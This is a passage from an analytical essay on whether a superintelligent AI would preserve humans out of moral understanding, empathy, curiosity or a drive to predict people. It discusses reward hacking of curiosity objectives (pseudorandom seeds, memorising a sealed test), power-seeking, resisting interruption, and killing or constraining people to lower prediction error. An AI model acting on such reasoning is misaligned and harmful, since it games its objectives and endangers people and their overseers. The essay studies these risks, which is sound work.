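Some philosophers think that moral beliefs are an exception to Hume's rule, or that moral judgments are more than beliefs. They accept motivational internalism, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines as the view that sincerely judging an action wrong is necessarily linked to having at least a minimal motivation not to do it. If they are right, an AI that understood humans well enough to judge that killing them was wrong would have some motivation to spare them, even if nobody had given it a separate desire to be good.

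Externalists think moral judgments motivate only agents who happen to have a relevant desire (Finlay 2012, *Metaethics*). They appeal to the "amoralist", someone apparently rational and strong-willed who seems to make moral judgments but remains utterly indifferent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Motivation*). Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and people with depression in this connection. For example, a depressed man may be certain that he ought to ring his mother but feel no inclination to do it.

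An internalist can reply that the psychopath doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong, and only repeats what other people call wrong. This defends internalism but makes it less useful to humans, because an AI could also repeat people's moral judgments without sharing them. Similarly, an anthropologist can learn that people in a village think it's wrong to whistle after dark, and predict who will be angry with a whistler, without becoming less willing to whistle herself.

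Bostrom similarly argues that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, an AI might plan superbly while lacking some faculty that full comprehension requires. *The domain of orthogonality* objects that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that he allows. They would certainly rule out an agent that fully understood morality and had no motivation to follow it. But an agent can predict people if it knows what *they* think is right, so studying humans might never lead it to make a moral judgment of its own.

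The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists what has to be true for morality to restrain a superintelligence. There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Humans also need the true morality to be in favour of keeping them. The writer of *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* gives odds of about 85% that there are objective moral truths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of each further condition, given the ones before it, is 80%, 50% and 80%. The chance that all four hold is then

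0.85 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27

The last condition could easily fail. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about what an AI should do if the true morality is to maximise pleasure. It should turn matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans and other animals keep the Milky Way and the AI converts the other hundred billion galaxies, but an AI that always did what this morality required would convert the Milky Way too. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts more generally that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

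Internalism also implies only a minimal motivation, which other goals could outweigh. But if keeping everyone alive takes as little as Turchin estimates, even a minimal motivation could be enough.

### Why would it stop thinking there?

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When they say that an AI could escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which covers nearly everything humans can think about. But they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, when they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

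Müller and Cannon imagine a program, AlphaGo+++, whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who fear such programs expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Since this reasoning already goes beyond the board, Müller and Cannon ask why it should never occur to the program that some things are more important than winning at Go. They write that the line between what it would and wouldn't consider "seems to be arbitrary."

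Häggström answers that the idea of giving up Go could occur to the program, but that the program would reject it, as an intelligent agent rejects the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. The program can compare goals only by how many games each would lead it to win, and by that standard giving up Go is nearly always a mistake. He allows exceptions, such as a paperclip maximiser that meets a stronger AI. The stronger AI threatens to destroy paperclips unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser changes its goal for the sake of paperclips, without having learned anything about the worth of ecosystems.

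The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a better goal by some more fundamental standard. Häggström replied that if it could, paperclips had never really been its goal. He later admitted that this is a bit circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal.

His reply works for an agent built around one precise goal. It works less well for an agent with many vague, conflicting goals, like a person's, because such an agent could revise some of them in light of the others. Müller and Cannon are right that an agent might revise its goals this way, but they give no reason to expect that it would end up caring about humans, and they say themselves that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

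### Feeling what humans feel

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher David Pearce (2019) argues, without relying on these claims about moral judgment, that an AI that didn't know how pain feels would be missing a fact about the world. Someone could know everything about nerves and how people behave after touching a hot stove without knowing what a burn feels like. Pearce thinks a mind that fully represented other people's pain would feel it. He compares this to mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which people who see somebody else being touched feel the touch on their own bodies. Such a mind couldn't hurt others wantonly, he argues, because it would suffer the pain itself. He thinks sociopaths, who know that their victims suffer but don't care, fail to understand that suffering, and that everyone else shares this failure to a lesser degree.

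Even if Pearce is right about what full understanding requires, an agent that studies humans may not need it. In *Biointelligence Explosion*, the longer essay the passage comes from, he argues that an AI without consciousness couldn't predict people by working out the physics of their atoms, because the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. That is no doubt true, but an AI could predict what people will do after a burn from what people have done after burns, just as forecasters predict the weather without following every molecule of air. Pearce accepts that statistics can predict a good deal of human behaviour, and that an AI with no feelings might convert the world's matter into something else.

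An AI that did feel human pain would have a reason to stop the pain, but not necessarily to preserve the human. A passenger who can't bear the sound of a crying baby may comfort the baby or put in earplugs. Similarly, the AI could make people happier, block its own feeling of their pain, or kill everyone painlessly. Pearce himself doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" on Earth, and suggests that it might turn a person's matter into "a blissful smart angel".

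Another problem is that if fully understanding a feeling meant sharing the motive that goes with it, an agent that fully understood a stamp collector would have to want stamps, and one that fully understood a sadist would have to enjoy cruelty. Pearce could reply that pain is special because its badness is part of how it feels, whereas the value of a stamp is not part of how a stamp feels to anyone. This seems reasonable, but it gives the agent a concern about pain, and what happens to humans depends on exactly what the agent cares about.

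| What the agent comes to value | What it would do with humans |
|---|---|
| What living people want for themselves | Keep the population, since most people want to live |
| The absence of pain | Cure pain, or end human life painlessly |
| As much pleasure as possible | Replace humans with something that feels more pleasure |
| Human minds, whatever they run on | Keep humans, or running copies if it regards them as people |

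Only the first of these clearly makes a substitute useless.

### Predicting people by imagining being them

Understanding might also lead to caring when a mind predicts others by using itself as a model. Suppose you want to know how a friend will react to losing his job. You imagine losing your own, notice that you feel sick and angry, and conclude that he will too. If some of the sickness stays with you afterwards, you have a reason of your own to help him.

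In *Sympathetic Minds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes "empathy", which is predicting another person by making one's own brain behave like theirs, from "sympathy", which is hurting when they hurt. He argues that empathy is the only practical way for people to predict each other, because human brains are too complicated to work out from scratch. Sympathy needs a separate explanation, and he suggests that it began with relatives, whose wants were usually related to passing on shared genes, and spread to allies who returned favours. This required only a small evolutionary change, because brains could already mirror other people.

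An AI wouldn't have to take that step, or even use the same method of prediction. Yudkowsky points out that it could create a separate model of a person and keep the model's reactions apart from its own. G Gordon Worley III made much the same objection in a comment on Pearce's passage, writing that the argument depends on a superintelligence modelling others with the same machinery it uses to model itself. This would also be a bad way for an AI very different from humans to predict them. For example, an AI that has never been hungry won't learn much about hunger by asking what it would do in a hungry person's place.

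An agent can accurately predict a feeling without adopting it. The titanium-cube AI in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* correctly simulates its happy future self and foresees that it would never want to change back, but it still refuses to make itself happy. Similarly, a poker player can imagine his opponent's fear of losing the house and then raise the bet.

*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* gives some reason to think that understanding humans and caring about them might be hard to separate. It suggests that apes evolved circuits for modelling other apes and learned to use the same circuits to model their own thoughts. If an AI came to understand itself in this way, its models of itself and of people might share a lot of machinery, and its predictions about people might affect its own motives. The post acknowledges that this is speculation even about apes.

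Psychopathy is the usual evidence that someone can predict people well without sympathizing with them. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. A psychopathic swindler can be good at cognitive empathy and have very little affective empathy. Pearce would say that the swindler's understanding is incomplete, but it is enough to defraud people. The two kinds of empathy can therefore separate even in a human brain, where evolution has connected them. Most people who are good at understanding others also have some sympathy for them, though, so psychopathy doesn't show that the two usually separate.

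Some AI safety researchers have tried to make language models treat others more like themselves, using a method they call self-other overlap. They train a model so that its internal activity when it processes a sentence about somebody else resembles its activity when it processes the matching sentence about itself. They hope this will make the model less inclined to deceive people. If it works, it is evidence that training can bring a model's treatment of others closer to its treatment of itself, but not that a model would become kinder just by learning more about people, because the researchers had to add the overlap. The method might even make a model worse at understanding people, which requires keeping their beliefs separate from its own. For example, a model that knows somebody has moved a woman's keys has to recognize that she doesn't know this in order to predict that she will look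 where she left them. And if a model doesn't value its own survival, treating others as it treats itself wouldn't lead it to value theirs.

### Does concern come with human writing?

Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they might be more like a friend imagining your feelings than like an alien studying you. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports an argument by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that such models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded request. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* goes much further and predicts that a superintelligence descended from language models will have the deep structure of human values built into it.

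In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues against expecting artificial superintelligence (ASI) to care about humans just because it understands them. He agrees that language models aren't ruthless by default, because he thinks they owe almost all their abilities to imitating humans, who mostly aren't ruthless either. But he thinks an AI can get arbitrarily far beyond its human data only through what he calls consequentialism, which means having desires about the future and searching for whatever actions fulfil them. Such an AI might turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a reason to drug people by force, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI, but he applies the same argument to language models that developers have modified to search this way.

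In the comments, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find that they have made as much scientific progress as human civilisation. The models would have needed some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that it would have to depend on which ideas helped them achieve their goals. Over the centuries, this would dilute the influence of the human writing they started with.

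A commenter replied that people in such a box would also choose ideas by their results, but wouldn't become ruthless, because they have social instincts. Perhaps a model could acquire something like those instincts by imitation and keep them while it learned. Byrnes answered that models are good at imitating "Joe today", or Joe after a month of studying mathematics, but not at imitating how Joe changes during the month. That is a reason to doubt that imitation alone could produce centuries of discoveries, but not a reason to think that an AI which did make them would lose its concern for people on the way. Byrnes says that evolution made humans non-ruthless by giving them social instincts, so he accepts that an agent can pursue goals over many years and still care about others. He thinks that nobody yet knows how to build an AI like that.

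An AI that began with real concern for people would have a reason to preserve that concern. Armstrong and Häggström both argue that agents generally try to keep their goals, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. They use the argument to explain why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal, but it applies equally to an AI that wants people to flourish. If such an AI foresaw that a thousand years of research would make it callous, it would try to do the research differently.

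An AI trained on human writing might not begin with such concern, because not all of that writing is kind. To predict both a nurse's letters and a murderer's, a model needs to understand both writers, but this understanding doesn't determine which of them it will resemble when it acts. Developers influence that through further training, which rewards some kinds of behaviour and discourages others. Musk's plan to tell Grok to expand human consciousness is therefore a better reason to hope that Grok would care about people than anything it might learn by studying them.

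## What would an agent do if learning itself were its goal?

An agent that never came to care about people might still keep them alive if it valued learning for its own sake. Its choice would depend on what counts as learning. Computer scientists have defined learning precisely in several ways, and agents that followed different definitions could behave very differently.

### Compression progress

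Schmidhuber's definition rests on the idea that understanding something lets you describe it more briefly. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the example of falling apples. Someone who knows nothing about gravity has to write down where each apple was at every moment. Someone who knows Newton's law can write down where and when each apple began to fall and work out the rest. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves by learning something like this:

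r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here h(≤t+1) is the agent's history, everything it has observed and done up to time t+1. The agent compresses its history with the program p(t) at time t and with p(t+1) one step later, when it may have learned something. C is the number of bits the history takes up under a given program, and r is the reward. Both programs compress the same history, so a longer history does not by itself lower the reward.

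An agent with this goal would find a blank wall boring, because it could compress its view of the wall to almost nothing from the start and would have no room to improve. It would find static on a screen just as boring, because no program can compress static. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful when they are easy to compress, and interesting while the agent is still learning to compress them. A tune, for example, is interesting only until you have learned its pattern. He therefore thinks this measure of interest favours science and art, because both produce things that look complicated until somebody sees the regularity in them.

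In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) imagines an agent in a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains a source of static. The agent soon learns to look for red boxes it hasn't opened yet.

Humans resemble red boxes in that much of what they do looks random to a newcomer but follows patterns the newcomer can learn. However, Schmidhuber's agent also loses interest in a subject if it could learn to compress something else with less effort. Humans would therefore have to compete for its interest with everything else it could study, including things it could build.

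### The hidden seed

Yudkowsky objected to this in the questions after Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the objection. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short number, called the seed, into a very long string of digits. The output of a good generator looks like static to anyone who doesn't know the seed, but the seed is enough to reproduce all of it. So an agent could build a sealed device that picks a seed, record the device's output, then open it and read the seed.

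Suppose the seed is 128 bits long and the device prints a billion bits. Until the agent opens the device, it has to store all billion bits. Afterwards it needs only the seed and a copy of the generator, which it can reuse for the next device. The table compares this with other recordings of a billion bits; the figures for the wall and the apples are invented.

| What the agent records | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after learning | Reward |
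|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Static | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| Falling apples, before and after Newton's law | 400,000,000 | 300,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| The device, before and after the agent reads the seed | 1,000,000,000 | 128 | 999,999,872 |

An agent can't save more bits than a recording takes up when it arrives, and the device gets almost all the way to that limit. Over the agent's whole life, if it starts with an empty history,

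total reward = bits that new observations take up on arrival − bits that the whole history takes up at the end

An agent that valued learning for its own sake would ideally study something that looks like random noise but turns out to contain almost no information. A red box that the agent can manufacture would serve this purpose, and the thousandth box would be as rewarding as the first. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this would seem hollow to a human, but the agent has no reason to avoid hollowness.

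To compare the device with people, we need an estimate of how much information people produce. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts it at about 10 bits a second. An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because a reader can often guess it from the ones before. The paper's other examples range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects.

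At 10 bits a second, a person would need more than three years without sleep to produce as many bits as the agent saves by reading one seed. All eight billion people together would produce about 80 billion bits a second, and the agent could save as many by reading 80 seeds a second. An ordinary laptop can generate a billion pseudorandom bits in less than a second, so by this measure eighty laptops could replace humanity.

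The figure of 10 bits leaves out a lot that a curious agent might want to know. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it counts only what changes the outcome of a task, so it excludes whether a typist blinks or presses a key slightly harder. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but thought that unconscious processes such as walking might have much higher rates. Even if the agent could learn from each person at a billion bits a second, roughly the rate at which Zheng and Meister think the human senses take in data, one laptop would still match one person, and the person would have to keep showing the agent new patterns at that rate forever.

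In another respect, the estimate probably overstates how much an agent would gain by studying humans. The typist's 10 bits a second measure what a reader who already knows English well still can't predict. An agent that knew English equally well could save at most 10 bits a second by studying the typist's text, and probably much less, because some of what people write follows no pattern that anyone could learn.

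### Could a better measure rule this out?

Schmidhuber does not seem to have answered the objection in print. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said that all attempts to make sure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed", because people will give their AIs many different goals. That suggests he wasn't relying on curiosity to make every AI safe, but it doesn't answer the objection for anyone who wants to rely on it.

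In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, the computer scientist Moshe Looks credits this objection to Steve Rayhawk and tries to answer it. He points out that it depends on how the agent counts computing time. If the agent ignores computing time, the output was already compressible before it read the seed. A short program could try every possible seed until one gave the right opening digits, then print the rest, so reading the seed wouldn't help the agent compress the output further.

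Schmidhuber suggests a version of C that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that halving the time counts as much as shortening the program by one bit. Trying every 128-bit seed takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as running the generator once, so by this measure reading the seed saves about a hundred bits instead of a billion.

Either version would leave the agent with almost no reason to build the devices, as long as it could give itself credit for a program it could never run. A computer that tried a billion billion seeds a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Looks thinks this makes the repair fail, because Schmidhuber intended compression progress for agents with limited computing power. Such an agent might compress its history with a neural network, which would find no pattern until somebody gave it the seed.

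Looks therefore suggests weighting the data so that the agent is rewarded for learning from books or pictures of faces but not from pseudorandom digits. This would stop the agent from building the devices, but the developers would have to decide in advance what was worth learning. Books and pictures of faces also don't require living people. An agent with these weights might generate its own novels and portraits, each with a hidden regularity to discover.

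A more recent repair takes away the agent's power to choose its own data. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, propose giving the agent a fixed test that it can't choose, change or train on, and rewarding it only when its errors on that test go down:

r(t) = E(t−1) − E(t)

E(t) is the agent's average error at time t. If its error goes up, the agent loses reward. When the rewards are added together, all the terms in the middle cancel, which leaves

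total reward = E(0) − E(T)

The agent's total reward equals its improvement by the final time T. An agent that spends all day reading seeds gets no better at the test, so it earns nothing. Mittal and Gupta also tried versions without one of the safeguards, using AI models that learned puzzles on coloured grids. When they scored a model on data it had selected itself, its apparent progress was about 40 times its real progress on the sealed test. When they stopped deducting reward for getting worse, a model could earn reward repeatedly by forgetting something and relearning it.

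The repair can fail with a very capable agent, because an agent that repeatedly sees a small test can memorise the answers. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, a model's apparent score improved by 2.39 while its real performance got worse by 1.50. They prove that such cheating can earn only a limited amount, but the limit is useless if the agent can memorise the whole test.

Even with a perfect test, humans would be safe only for a time. Errors can't fall for ever, so the total reward is finite. Once an agent reaches the lowest possible error on a test about humans, it loses its reason to study them. The reward from Schmidhuber's original measure never runs out, which is why an agent can exploit it endlessly. Developers could keep the test's reward from running out by adding new questions about living people every year. That might protect humans, but only because the developers had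 made the agent's goal about living humans.

### Information gain and the noisy television

Another way of defining learning is by how much less uncertain the agent becomes. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, describe an agent whose only goal is to gather as much information as it can about an unknown world. It begins with a list of hypotheses about how the world works and gives each of them a probability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the information gain from an observation as the agent's uncertainty before it minus the uncertainty afterwards:

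information gain = H(before) − H(after), where H = −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν)

Here ν is a hypothesis, w(ν) is the probability the agent gives it, and Σ sums over all the hypotheses. The agent chooses the actions with the highest expected gain. Suppose it thinks a mushroom is equally likely to be poisonous or harmless to people. It has 1 bit of uncertainty, and it can gain 1 bit of information by feeding the mushroom to somebody. It would gain nothing by feeding the same kind of mushroom to a second person.

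Noise doesn't trap this agent. Television static is impossible to predict, but once the agent knows it is watching static, watching more doesn't change its beliefs. Some earlier designs rewarded an agent for being surprised or for making prediction errors, and such an agent could watch static forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, shows it in a simple grid world with a source of random signals next to the agent's starting position. Two agents that seek unpredictable observations stop exploring and watch the source, while the agent that seeks information gain explores normally. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of agent eventually do as well as possible in a world without chance, so noise causes the difference between them.

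Later methods waste less time on noise. Mittal and Gupta gave the same learning system 24 families of puzzles that it could learn and 8 that were pure noise, and changed only what earned it a reward. One method they compared, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), predicts only the features of an observation that help identify the agent's own actions. Another, random network distillation (RND), rewards the agent when it can't yet predict how a fixed, randomly built network will respond to what the agent sees.

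| What earns a reward | Share of training spent on noise | Accuracy on the sealed test |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in prediction | 50% | 33.8% |
| ICM | 18% | 34.7% |
| RND | 25% | 37.1% |
| Progress on the sealed test | 22% | 38.7% |
| Nothing (puzzles chosen evenly) | 25% | 37.6% |

Progress on the sealed test came close to the 39.1% the system reached when it practised only on the learnable puzzles. ICM and RND did slightly worse than an even choice, so a method can avoid noise without being very good at finding what is worth learning. But designers can clearly deal with noise, so the case against a curious AI shouldn't rest on the idea that it would prefer noise to people.

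Information gain also handles the hidden seed much better than compression progress does. An agent can have at most 128 bits of uncertainty about a 128-bit seed, so it can't gain more than that by reading the seed, however much the device has printed. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that an agent that starts with finite uncertainty can gain only a finite amount of information. Such an agent would have a reason to study humans, but it would end up in the same position as the agent that had mastered its test.

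### What happens to the subjects of the experiments?

The agent that tests the mushroom gains 1 bit whether the person lives or dies. The formula includes what happens to the person only as something to observe.

The agent does have some reason to be careful. Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it could learn little or nothing. They also prove that it learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, so it might learn what killing everyone would do without trying it. But human extinction wouldn't be a trap for the agent, because it would still have the rest of the universe to explore. It would lose only what it still expected to learn from people. A biologist with one specimen of a rare beetle would learn all she could by watching it before dissecting it, but an agent with eight billion people to study could start destructive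 experiments right away, since it would still have others to observe.

Thorough exploration brings a further danger. Schmidhuber's 2008 paper expressly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat", but Cohen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it will. Their theorem covers reward-seeking agents that explore enough to be sure of eventually doing as well as possible, from wherever they have ended up, in any world a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying things, because an action that has always turned out badly might turn out well next time. If no course of action gives the agent nearly the maximum reward for ever, then for *any* event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent reaches a point after which it never again has a recognisable chance of causing it.

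Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with the agent destroying itself, but the theorem applies equally to the death of the last human. Humans could survive such an agent only if they were permanently out of its reach. Two of the designs that Cohen and colleagues discuss, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information gain, so this kind of curiosity does not protect humans.

The theorem doesn't specify when any of this would happen, and it might take longer than the stars will last. It also applies only to agents that rule out no computable world, not even one where killing everybody leads to paradise. A sensible AI would presumably rule that world out, but it would then lose the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues recommend something similar. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, and is more likely to do so the more information it expects to gain. In the long run it does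 at least as well as the mentor. A human mentor probably wouldn't try causing human extinction, although Mentee consults the mentor less and less as it learns.

A curious agent would probably also want power. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) examines Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that plans by predicting its own behaviour, and argues that part of the agent's formula amounts to a bonus for "empowerment", which is roughly the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. Such an agent prefers situations where it has many possible actions and still has things to find out. The paper warns that even an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity could seek power as a result.

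*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* connects learning with power more simply. An agent can ignore free information, so having it never reduces the agent's options and often adds to them. Neither argument shows that a curious agent would kill anyone. But like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, it would have a motive to stop people from interrupting it, even if it wanted to keep them as research subjects.

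### The most efficient means

Yudkowsky and Soares think the hidden seed is one example of a general rule, which they defend in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also in the online supplement to their book. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry. It could rearrange the atoms in human bodies into something more symmetrical and turn human cities into factories that make symmetrical objects faster, so it wouldn't need to spare humans for their symmetrical bodies or the many wheels they make. Even if it had an odd idea of symmetry that ranked humans very highly, it could clone the most symmetrical human alive instead of keeping everyone else. Likewise, they say, living humans won't be the maximum of whatever exactly an AI tries to maximise when it seeks truth.

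This is a strong argument against goals that simply add things up. If every bit is worth the same wherever it comes from, an agent should put all its resources into the source that yields the most bits per unit of resource, and people are very unlikely to be that source.

Musk answered Patel that the extra robots an AI could build in place of humanity would all be the same. He was in effect arguing that variety matters as well as quantity. A museum with a thousand Roman coins and no shoes would learn more from an old shoe than from another coin, even if coins are much better finds. If an agent values variety in this way, showing that humans are not the most informative thing it could study isn't enough to show that it has no reason to preserve them.

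One can test this with a simple formula. Suppose that the more an agent studies one kind of thing, the less it gains from studying it further:

value = ln(1 + a₁r₁) + ln(1 + a₂r₂) + …

Here r is the amount of resources the agent spends on a kind of thing, and a measures how much it gets from that kind at the start. The next unit of resources is worth a/(1 + ar). Suppose the agent has a million units, and a is 0.1 for humans and 1,000 for everything else. The agent should spend something on humans if 0.1 is more than the next unit would be worth elsewhere.

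| Other kinds of thing to study | Resources for each of them | Value of one more unit spent on them | Does the agent keep humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | It is indifferent |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | No |

Humans are ten thousand times worse than the alternatives in every row, yet the agent keeps them in the first two rows. So Musk is right that a taste for variety can protect something inefficient. But it protects humans only while there are few other kinds of thing to study relative to the agent's resources. The million different varieties of robot that Patel suggests would remove that protection.

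The result also depends on what counts as a different kind. Schmidhuber's measure gives full credit for every new seed, though to a human all the devices are the same. Developers would need a standard that groups a million seeds into one kind but puts humans in a kind of their own. A coarser standard might group humans with other apes, and the agent could then get all the variety it wanted from chimpanzees. A finer one would make every person a separate kind, but also every robot and snowflake. If the standard were whatever people find importantly different, the goal would again be partly about humans.

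Variety is an even weaker reason to keep people as they are, because the agent could breed or engineer humans who differ from each other more than people do now. It might also find only part of a human interesting. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines that the most complex thing about people is how their fingerprints form, and that the AI grows a trillion fingers in vats. He also asks whether, after a thousand years of studying human happiness, the AI might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting and replace humans with them.

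### Training an agent to be curious

Alexander's main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI the kind of curiosity they have in mind. Developers can only reward and punish what an AI does, and many different goals could produce the behaviour they reward. He imagines that Musk rewards an AI whenever it does something that looks curious. The AI discovers Mayan cities in the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity anyone can think of.

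The agent's goal might be to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on the ones that interest humans. While the agent is weak, the best way to do this is to explore. Once it is powerful enough, it could meet the goal by destroying the solar system, because it can be completely certain about what is in an empty one. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist. It would then have no interest in what future children might do, and might forbid people to have children, since they would make the world harder to know.

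Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that xAI has already run into this difficulty. The company instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident is good evidence that xAI could not foresee what Grok would do with an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want after years of training, because a model can follow an instruction badly whatever its goals are.

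A mistake in training could also work in humans' favour. If people judge which discoveries are interesting, the AI might come to want people to be interested in its discoveries. It would then need an audience, which is a better reason to keep humans than anything in Schmidhuber's formula. But it might also find that drugged people are the easiest to interest. Developers could also hardly rely on this particular mistake happening.

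Alexander thinks developers should train AIs to follow orders before trying to make them curious. Musk could then order his AI to be as curious as possible, and if it started vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop. An AI that Musk had trained from the beginning to care only about satisfying its curiosity would have no reason to obey.

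## Would an agent that wants to predict humans leave them as they are?

A curious agent can benefit from being surprised, but an agent that wants to predict people has made an error whenever they surprise it. It can reduce its errors by understanding people better, and sometimes also by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Whether it has a reason to change them depends on which of at least three goals "predicting humans" refers to.

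### Three goals called prediction

Suppose the agent wants to make as few errors as possible about *whatever humans there are*. If it gave an outcome the probability *p*, its error is −log₂ *p* bits, which is small for outcomes it expected and large for outcomes it thought unlikely. The lowest average error it can achieve for a person's choices is H = −Σ p log₂ p, the same formula as the uncertainty in information gain, where *p* is now how often the person takes each option.

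| How the person chooses | Lowest average cost per choice | Best possible number of right guesses in 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly among eight options | 3 bits | 125 |
| Between two options, 90% and 10% of the time | 0.47 bits | 900 |
| Always the same option | 0 bits | 1,000 |
| The person is dead | No choices, so no cost | 0 |

The agent can't get below 3 bits per choice with the person in the first row, however well it understands her. But if it removes six of her options and gets her to prefer one of the other two, that figure falls by about 2.5 bits.

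What the agent would do to people depends on how its developers score its predictions. If they count total error in bits, the agent can't do better than having everyone dead, because dead people make no choices to predict. If they count average error per choice, the agent gains by getting rid of the people who are hardest to predict. Suppose half the population averages 3 bits of error per choice and the other half 0.47. The overall average is about 1.73, and it falls to 0.47 once the first half is gone. If the developers give the agent a point for every right guess, it has a strong reason to preserve the population and even enlarge it, but preferably in something like a prison, where a fixed routine makes people easy to predict.

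An agent might instead want to make few errors about humans *as they are now*. Killing or simplifying people wouldn't reduce those errors, just as changing how the French vote today wouldn't make a historian's account of Napoleon more accurate. The agent would have a reason to keep people while they were its best evidence, but they would become worse evidence every year. In a century almost everyone alive now will be dead, and their great-grandchildren will be a poor guide to them. The agent should therefore study today's people thoroughly and store the results. If it still needed living people to check its model against, it would want them never to change, even in their slang and music.

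Finally, an agent might answer questions about humans accurately without caring what happens to them, just as a thermometer measures a fever without acting to prolong it. Such an agent has no reason to harm people or to preserve them.

### The dark room

Some cognitive scientists think human minds work rather like the agent that wants few errors. According to their theory, predictive processing, a mind's main aim is to minimise the errors in its predictions about its own experience. Critics object that such a mind should shut itself in a dark, silent room, where nothing happens and nearly every prediction comes true, yet people don't do this. In 2012, Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this "dark-room problem" as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

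Hunger would soon drive most people out of the room, but it gives an agent that only minimises prediction error no reason to leave, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict (Sun and Firestone, *The Dark Room Problem*, 2020). Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". A better reply is that exploring reduces prediction errors in the long run. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that minimising long-term error naturally leads to curiosity. But people also dance, ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and Sun and Firestone doubt that all of this improves their predictions.

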